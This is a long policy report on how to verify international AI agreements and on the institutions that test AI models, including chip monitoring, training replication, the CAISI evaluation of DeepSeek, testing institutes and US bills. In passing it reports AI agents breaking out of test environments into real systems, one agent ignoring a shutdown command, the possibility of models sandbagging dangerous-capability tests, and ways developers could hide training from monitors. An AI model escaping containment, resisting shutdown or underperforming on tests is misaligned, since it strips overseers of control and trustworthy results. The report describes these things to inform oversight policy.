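Export controls add to this problem because a policy that slows a rival down can also make it harder to monitor. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. American officials could probably have monitored those sites more easily than sites in China.

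A large data centre is difficult to hide from satellites because it needs a lot of land, power and cooling. But satellite images don't show how many chips are inside or whether they are the kind used for AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. They expect national intelligence agencies to search for undeclared sites and pass on what they find, as these agencies do with nuclear technology. The United States could contribute a lot of intelligence, though China might dismiss an accusation based on evidence it was not allowed to see.

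Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can ask what the chips were used for. For example, a hypothetical site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. The developer accounts for 500,000 of them with a declared training run and 300,000 with serving customers. The remaining 100,000 would be enough for a secret ten-day run on all 10,000 chips, but the chips might also have been idle, and nobody outside the building can tell which.

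Some suspicions will be wrong. Suppose monitors cover 200 data centres, one of which is cheating. If they flag a cheating site 95 per cent of the time but also flag 5 per cent of honest sites, they will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Inspectors would have to enter ten honest data centres whose owners would worry about trade secrets.

Better technology could reduce the number of visits, but much of it doesn't exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. They are therefore hopeful about verification, provided governments want an agreement badly enough. But relying on access instead of technology would require rivals to show each other more of what they most want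 to hide.

### Monitoring traffic and repeating training

Monitoring the data that moves between chips is one way to check what they are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange results. Serving customers usually needs less traffic between distant parts of a data centre, because a small group of chips can answer each question. A device on the network cables could therefore flag a likely training run by measuring the volume of traffic, without reading the data.

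This distinction is becoming less clear. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding good answers, and generating those attempts looks a lot like serving customers. A cheating developer could also add meaningless traffic to confuse the monitor, or train more slowly to keep traffic low.

The other method is to repeat part of a declared training run. Yonadav Shavit described a version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data and settings used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks that it leads to the next copy.

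Inspectors need less computation if they check intervals at random. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and lies about 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false interval, using 6 per cent of the original computation. If the developer lied about only one interval, the chance would be 6 per cent. The method is therefore likely to catch large deceptions, such as a run that used twice the declared computation, but likely to miss a brief addition of dangerous data.

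To repeat a declared run, inspectors would need the model and its training data, which are the developer's main secrets, so the repeat would have to take place on computers that both sides trusted. Even an honest repeat may not match exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. Repeating a declared run also can't reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors need the count of chip-days as well.

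Developers already save copies of their models during training, so this method is closer to use than most, but rival states have yet to try it on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches that could eventually back one another up. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. The approaches that rely on people need no new hardware, but the United States can't protect a whistleblower who works in a Chinese data centre.

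### Guarantees built into the chips

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that handles everything going in or out. This guarantee processor would track the chip's work and sign statements about it with a secret key. Many devices could combine their statements into one, such as "this model used less computation than the agreed limit", without revealing the amount used. The enclosure would erase the key if anyone tried to open it, and could also destroy the chip.

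The same device could report a chip's rough location, or confirm that a model had scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities without showing anyone the model. In principle, it could also show whether residents are using the same version of ChatGPT that an institute tested, which was the Maltese minister's question. But a developer might train a model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and checking for such training without exposing private details is difficult too.

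Some parts of the design already exist. By April 2025, Nvidia's chips could encrypt and partly verify work on a single chip, and the company had suggested that its next generation would do this across several chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the full design is feasible, though early versions might be less secure. The enclosure has to withstand a government that has the device in its own building and as much time as it wants to break in. Chips made before the devices were ready would need another kind of oversight.

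Ensuring that the devices are made honestly would be a large task. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc in the factories, and separate parties to make and test the guarantee processors. Inspectors would also take apart about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one. The chance would be 95 per cent with 3,000 altered devices, but only 0.1 per cent with one. Secretly training a large model would take many altered devices, while stealing a model might take just one, so sampling would be much better at enforcing a limit on training than at preventing theft.

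### Why both sides must be able to open the device

A leader with the best chip designers might offer to build these devices for everyone. Its rival would have good reason to refuse, because a device that can report on a chip, and perhaps switch it off, would be a good place to hide a means of sabotage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, but Chinese officials couldn't settle the matter on the company's word alone.

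Aarne and Petrie cite older suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Publishing a design helps, but experts can miss a subtle weakness even when they can see the whole design. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest an international review in which the designers justify each choice. If that is not enough, rivals could design the device together from the start. Joint design would help most with the enclosure, because engineers have better ways to prove that software and processor designs are correct than to prove that an enclosure is secure.

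Rivals who can't work together could each build their own version of the security parts. All data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. One side's enclosure could also sit inside the other's. Duplicating the security equipment might add 10 per cent to the cost of a chip instead of 5. The rivalry between the suppliers would make the device more trustworthy for other countries. Malta, for example, could rely on it without trusting either the United States or China, as long as it believed the two were not working together against it.

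The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve a similar problem with nuclear weapons. They signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping arms control progress.

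Plutonium from weapons was harder to measure, because a detailed reading of its radiation can reveal how the weapon works. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that hid the reading. Detectors measured a sealed container, a computer compared the results with agreed limits, and an "information barrier" hid everything except a green or red light. A green light might mean that the container held at least an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, without revealing the exact amount.

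The owner of the plutonium worried that the equipment would leak secrets, and the inspectors worried that the owner had rigged it to give a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The copy that has measured the plutonium stays behind, so the inspectors can't use it to take secrets out. A Russian laboratory built such a system with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, but the two governments never put one into routine use.

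AI inspectors could borrow the information barrier and the random choice of equipment. But they have no equivalent of plutonium, which a detector identifies by a physical property, because a model's owner could train it to behave differently during an inspection. The total amount of computation would be the easiest thing to check while revealing only a green light, but it is a weaker indicator of danger than a test of the model.

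The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, had similar safeguards for equipment. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, and could even supply its own aircraft. The sensors still worked when the United States and Russia stopped consenting to the flights and left the treaty, in 2020 and 2021 respectively.

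### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

A leader can test a rival's model without the rival's consent if anyone can download it. On 30 September 2025 the American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI ran copies on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests.

The centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The same model answered 94 per cent of plainly harmful requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American models. The best American model also solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also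 found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

The evaluators worked for a department that promotes American AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. The comparison included no models from third countries. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford objected that the evaluation had found no backdoors or spyware and had presented weak safeguards as something more sinister. His criticism of the presentation is fair, but it doesn't refute the findings on hijacking.

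The test of political narratives is easier to dispute because it depends on who decides what is misleading. Officials in Beijing would have written different questions, and a Maltese official might want to know how American models do on Beijing's questions.

A laboratory in Singapore or Beijing could repeat the hijacking attacks on the same models, at least where the centre has published its method, and this is the best protection against bias. Outsiders couldn't repeat a hostile evaluation of an unreleased model, so they would have to decide whether to believe the evaluator or the developer.

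The evaluation also tested behaviour and did not try to verify what DeepSeek had said about its work, for example that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. A downloaded copy shows what the model can do, but not how many hours went into training it or whether the company has a better model it hasn't released. To verify those things, American inspectors would need China's agreement to go through the chain of declarations and checks.

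Even this limited kind of test depends on decisions by both governments. The centre published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the US government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and asked that the centre be free to continue. The office also noted that an executive order had set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. If tests of Chinese models moved into that process, other countries would lose the warnings and the chance to check them.

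China may also make its models harder to get. Anews reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. Depending on how China applied them, these controls could keep foreign evaluators from testing its most dangerous models, which are the ones they would most want to test.

### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had held separate AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. During President Xi's visit to Washington later in September 2026, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*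 (2026).

Bessent, who leads the American side, hoped the talks would produce a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by groups other than governments (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They could exchange these practices without inspecting anything. For example, the Network's guidance on testing is already public, and China could follow it without joining the Network.

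The incident channel would need more preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need to employ technical staff to do this work. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

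The affected country can partly verify incidents of that kind itself. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital would notice, and China could ask why no warning had come. An accident inside an American laboratory would leave no such evidence in China. The channel is therefore likely to be most reliable for harm that crosses the border and least reliable for early signs of danger that a developer would prefer not to disclose.

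After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector who saw an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had made the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

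The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but no public account of it had appeared by 4 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in inspections. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), but the UN's current plans don't include an inspector. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations now allow. He thinks China is close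 enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

Joint research on verification would be a more modest next step than inspections. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, but warn that either side could hide a backdoor in anything the two build together. American and Chinese engineers could start with a test device that held no real secrets and let each team try to break the other's work. Neither government has announced such a project.

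## What testing for others requires and what today's institutions have

Several institutions already test AI models and share some of their findings, though the United States and China may be years away from inspecting each other's AI work. How far other countries can rely on these institutions depends on the institutions' resources.

### Eight requirements

Suppose Malta asks a foreign institute whether OpenAI's next model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and wants an answer before its residents start using the model. The institute would need:

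- access to the unreleased model, because a fault that testers find after release is already in users' hands
- specialist staff, who can tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test was badly set up
- computing power, to repeat long tests many times
- a secure test facility, to protect the model from thieves and to keep its attacks away from real systems
- legal authority, in case the developer refuses to cooperate
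- steady money, because every new model needs new tests
- independence, so that neither the developer nor the institute's own government can change an unwelcome finding
- the ability to publish, or at least to send Malta the results.

Funding lets a tester hire staff and buy computing power and secure rooms, but it doesn't guarantee a developer's permission. Funding from the companies whose models it tests can also make a tester less independent. Anthropic's promise in June to provide computing power for American government tests may have eased a shortage while making the government's testers more dependent on a developer.

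Testing agents takes a lot of staff time. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 news report, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Suppose an institute gives an agent 50 tasks and runs each one ten times because the results vary. If a specialist needs an hour to read the record of each attempt, reviewing one model takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Another AI model could read the records faster, but somebody would still have to check its judgements.

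The computing bill grows in a similar way. If each of those 500 attempts costs $40 (again, an invented figure), the test costs $20,000. Running it with and without the model's safeguards, at each of five time limits for the agent, would bring the total to $200,000. Testers have good reason to vary the time limit, since an agent that fails within an hour might succeed if an attacker lets it run for a day.

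### The American centre

CAISSI has $10 million a year for all this work. AP reports that this is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, 20 specialists would cost CAISSI $6 million and leave $4 million for everything else. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

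The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, which contains the centre, was running both.

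AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. NIST's list shows that the centre still published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. The halt matters most to other countries, because if the centre now tests models without publishing the results, its work may still protect Americans without informing officials in a country such as Malta.

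The centre's independence is in doubt too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

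Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a foreign government would gain little from a better-funded centre that still kept its results secret.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a proposed rewrite of the bill, would solve some of these problems. It would establish a testing centre at NIST by law and authorise $20 million a year for it, although Congress would have to provide the money separately. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. It could also share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries, such as China.

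The rewrite is much weaker on publication and authority. The director could publish an evaluation but would not have to, and could disclose information from a developer only with its consent. The centre could not regulate anyone, and its founding law would expire after five years. Even with $20 million, its budget would be about a quarter of the British institute's current one.

### British, European and private testers

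UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By the time of DSIT's 2025–26 annual report, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. DSIT calls it the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. DSIT is not a neutral judge, but the institute's staff numbers and budget make the claim plausible.

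The institute's access to models has often been excellent. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But this access depends on agreements with developers. It did not extend to Mythos 5.1 a few months later, and more money would not have changed that.

Britain is also moving its testing institute closer to its head of government. In July, a minister announced that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move could help the institute get other departments to act on its findings, but it could also make it harder for the institute to publish findings that embarrass the prime minister. The institute has continued to publish, unlike CAISI.

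The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, fine them, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers apply only to developers that offer their models in the EU, so a model still inside an American laboratory may be out of reach, and a developer could avoid the rules by not selling its model in Europe.

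Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have specialist staff and are independent of any government, but AP noted that developers can limit their access or stop using them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Although he is promoting a bill for such reviews, he is probably right about clearances, since testing whether a model could help to build a weapon may depend on classified information.

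| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with no early access to Mythos 5.1 | Uncertain before a model enters the EU market | By invitation |
| Staff | Recent departures, no permanent director | Over 100 technical staff | Commission officials, with outside experts | Small specialist teams |
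| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, inferred from AP's comparison | From the EU budget | Donations, grants or fees |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None | Information requests, evaluations, fines, withdrawal of models | None |
| Main threat to independence | White House control | Closeness to the prime minister | Political pressure on the Commission | Dependence on developers for access |
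| Publication | Halted, according to AP | Regular reports and open tools | Depends on confidentiality rules | Reports, within limits agreed with developers |

None of the four institutions has everything a foreign government would want. One with UK AISI's staff and the AI Office's powers would come close, but Britain has left the EU and neither has proposed a joint testing body.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

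The US government has a separate arrangement for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered it on 2 June and that officials finished the framework by early August, weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Senator Budd's office, the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of developing a classified test.

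The order stresses that the government does not want to hold back innovation with burdensome rules, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It also rules out using the framework as a licensing system. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra anyway, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

Outsiders can't check whether he was right. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential and that nobody had to publish the results or reveal which companies had taken part. If a developer left out its most dangerous model, Malta might never know.

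The 30 days could also delay foreign testers because, according to MeriTalk, they come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. If a developer used all 30 days and released its model five days later, UK AISI would have at most five days to test it before release. If the institute needed two weeks to test the model properly, it would have to publish an incomplete result or finish after the release. More staff might shorten some tests but could not make the American review end sooner.

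### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Several members of Congress want to replace voluntary testing with a power to stop dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give this power to the commerce secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so fraud against a few hundred Maltese residents would not qualify.

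A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day. A company could demand a quick hearing at which the department would have to justify its decision. These limits would make the power more predictable than the export controls that cut off Fable 5 in June, though the bill might not prevent the government from using export controls again on other grounds.

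The bill would also give private evaluators more power. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who could see the developers' unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Each developer would still choose its own verifier, but Congress's auditors would report annually on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

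Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary for AI security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The department could therefore gain the power to stop a model before it has enough staff to judge when to use that power.

Anthropic has promoted a draft with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on their own proposal to let the government block unsafe models.

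Two other bills would involve different agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers submit models to the NSA before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the NSA would have 30 days for its review, which it could extend by another 30.

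If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the NSA's capacity to test would limit the law's effect. If developers submitted 20 models a year and the agency could finish 12 reviews on time, eight models could be released without a completed review. A mandatory test with too few testers might be worse than a voluntary one, because users could assume that the government had approved every model on sale.

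None of these proposals was law at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, which may make stricter rules more likely. But any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

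### What the tests have measured

UK AISI's most demanding published cyber test includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The agent begins with little access and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one computer to another until it controls the network. Each step depends on earlier ones, so the test measures how reliably an agent can carry out a long attack, which separate hacking puzzles don't. Small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference over the whole attack. An agent that succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time would complete all 32 only about 19 per cent of the time, while one that succeeded at each step 99 per cent of the time would complete them about 73 per cent of the time.

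With the same computing allowance, the average number of steps that models completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, the institute reported that an early version of Mythos had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-protected bank, but it is a useful warning for a small company or hospital with nobody watching its network at night.

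DualChem tests chemistry instead. Its 600 questions have a practical advantage over a simulated attack because evaluators can put them to many models and compare the scores. They have tested about 30 models this way, which comes to roughly 18,000 answers if each model answers every question once.

The number of questions limits how finely a test can distinguish between models. If a model answers half of 600 questions correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. A gap of two points between two models could easily be chance. A gap of 20 points would be much stronger evidence, but only of which model knew more chemistry. Making a chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test can't measure how much a model would help with those.

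Tests of cyberattack and chemistry capabilities, unlike tests of fraud, are useful far from where they were designed. A model that can attack a simulated British network could probably attack a similar one in Malta, and a chemistry test applies in any country because the chemistry is the same.

### Tests that become too easy

A test stops being informative when the best models pass nearly all of it. Testers can then tell that a model can handle the hardest tasks, but not how much more it can do.

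METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its collection would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model completed three of those five tasks, its true success rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. A government would learn very little from that result about whether the model could do a week's work without help.

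METR can write harder tasks, but doing so takes a long time. Suppose it wanted 50 new 40-hour tasks and had three experts do each one to measure how long people take. That would require 6,000 hours of expert work, or about a year for three people, before any model attempted a task. With enough money, METR could hire 150 experts and finish that work in a week, but it would still have to design and check the tasks first, and developers might release better models in the meantime.

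Money helps even less with the most advanced tests. Few people can write a realistic month-long research problem, and many of them work for the developers. Judging the results is also difficult when the model has produced something its examiners don't fully understand. A leading state or developer may have the most experts, but its lead makes the problem worse because the most capable models are the first to exceed what the tests can measure.

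An attack on a network is complete once the agent controls the network. UK AISI can make its simulation harder by adding defenders, but would then have to retest older models to compare them with new ones. A test shared by ten countries would take even longer to change, because all ten would have to agree on the new version.

### Tests that cause harm

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", which means the models had been told to attack systems. Anthropic's agents also breached the systems of real organisations during tests that year.

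These were two of the richest and most experienced developers, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Testers face a tradeoff between realism and safety. An agent with no internet connection can't attack a stranger's computer, but it also can't look up a software flaw as a real attacker would, so the test may understate its ability. Removing the model's safeguards makes the measurement more accurate, but it also makes any escape more serious.

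Testers can reduce the danger by giving the agent a copy of part of the internet, strictly limiting outgoing traffic and having people watch the agent while it works. But each protection needs testing too, and a more capable agent is more likely to get around it. Tom's Hardware described an OpenAI agent that kept running after a shutdown command until people intervened manually. A testing centre therefore needs a power or network cutoff that the agent can't reach.

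The risk also weakens the case for many small testing institutes. More institutes would give countries more independent results, but each one that tested unreleased models would need secure facilities, and the least careful could cause an accident that affected everyone. Countries with little money would do better to test released models for fraud or bad advice and leave the most dangerous experiments to a few well-equipped centres. Those centres would need rules on who warns the victims and who pays if a test goes wrong.

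American legislators haven't settled this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

### Which services are available now

Open testing tools and general methods are the services closest to being ready for everyone. UK AISI has the staff and money to maintain them, and they require neither legal power nor access to secret information.

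NIST and the Network can supply draft standards, but they depend partly on staff and leadership that the American centre now lacks. This weakness would be fairly easy to fix, because writing a good test procedure doesn't require a developer's permission. Getting companies to follow the procedure is harder, and outside the EU it mostly depends on persuasion.

No candidate yet offers other countries a dependable service for testing unreleased models. UK AISI has the best public record, but a developer can refuse it access. The American government has more power over the developers and can ask to see models first, but it has promised other countries neither tests nor results. The AI Office might be able to insist on a test once a model is on sale in Europe, which would be too late to prevent harm in the first few days.

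A company's statements about its models are harder to verify. Anthropic has started to let in embedded evaluators, who could check some of these statements, and the AI Office could demand records. Neither can currently assure Malta that the model its residents use is always the one a government institute tested. Nobody has the access or the trusted equipment that inspectors would need to verify agreements between the United States and China.

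Warning other countries about a dangerous model in an emergency should be easier, because the tester only has to send a message. UK AISI could send one if it found the problem itself, though it would have to rely on the developer or the US government to withdraw the model.

The Maltese minister's question about phishing is one of the easiest to answer, because ChatGPT is already publicly available. Local testers need only an ordinary subscription and OpenAI's permission. They can repeat the test after each update, but they cannot find out what OpenAI plans to release next.

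## How well capacity scores have predicted performance in other fields

Malta would ideally know how good a foreign institute was before relying on it in an emergency. AI testing is too new for anyone to have rated the institutes and then seen how they coped with a disaster. Other fields have a longer record. Researchers and international organisations have scored countries on epidemic readiness and airline supervision, and laboratories have taken formal tests for decades.

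### How researchers scored countries for pandemics

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, based on 140 questions. These covered a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international rules, and wider risks such as political instability. The researchers deliberately used only public information, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared*. A country could therefore get credit for publishing an emergency plan even if few of its hospitals were familiar with it.

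CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States ranked first with a score of 83.5, the United Kingdom ranked second, and the average score was just over 40. The United States also led four of the six categories, and its lowest ranking was 19th, in the category for wider risks.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a different method, the voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A country's officials first assess the capacities that a treaty, the International Health Regulations, requires it to have. Foreign experts then visit, and the two sides agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each capacity. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found an average score of 2.70 across 96 countries, which scored highest on detecting outbreaks.

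### How the scores compared with COVID-19 deaths

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both scores with COVID-19 deaths reported by 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per million people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, though it should be negative if readiness saves lives. The two scores correlated closely with each other (0.82), so agreement between two assessments is weak evidence that either one predicts performance. Most published tests of the index against the pandemic concluded that it had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

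These comparisons were unfair to the well-prepared countries in at least two ways. Countries with good laboratories and death records count more of their dead, while countries with weak systems have often missed the great majority of theirs. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate.

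Suppose two countries of 10 million people each had 20,000 excess deaths (the numbers are invented). One has 2 million people over 65 and the other has 500,000. If the American death rate was 1 per cent for people over 65 and 0.1 per cent for everyone else, those rates would produce 28,000 deaths in the older country and 14,500 in the younger one. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are therefore 0.71 and 1.38. By this measure the younger country did almost twice as badly, although the same share of its people died.

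Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom and found that the correlation changed direction as the pandemic went on.

| Countries | Deaths compared with the index | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Reported deaths per million, to July 2020 | 0.31 |
| Major EU countries and the UK | Reported deaths per head, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
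| Major EU countries and the UK | Reported deaths per head, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
| 183 countries | Estimated excess deaths per head, 2020–21 | 0.11 |
| 183 countries | Estimated excess deaths, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

The index looks better after these corrections, but not good enough to choose a supplier by. A correlation of −0.39 means that the score accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences between countries, which is the square of the correlation. The result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths, the relationship disappeared.

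Some of the study's researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in defending it. Still, adjusting for age is plainly right, and they got nearly identical results with the 2021 edition of the index and the 2019 edition, which was finished before the pandemic.

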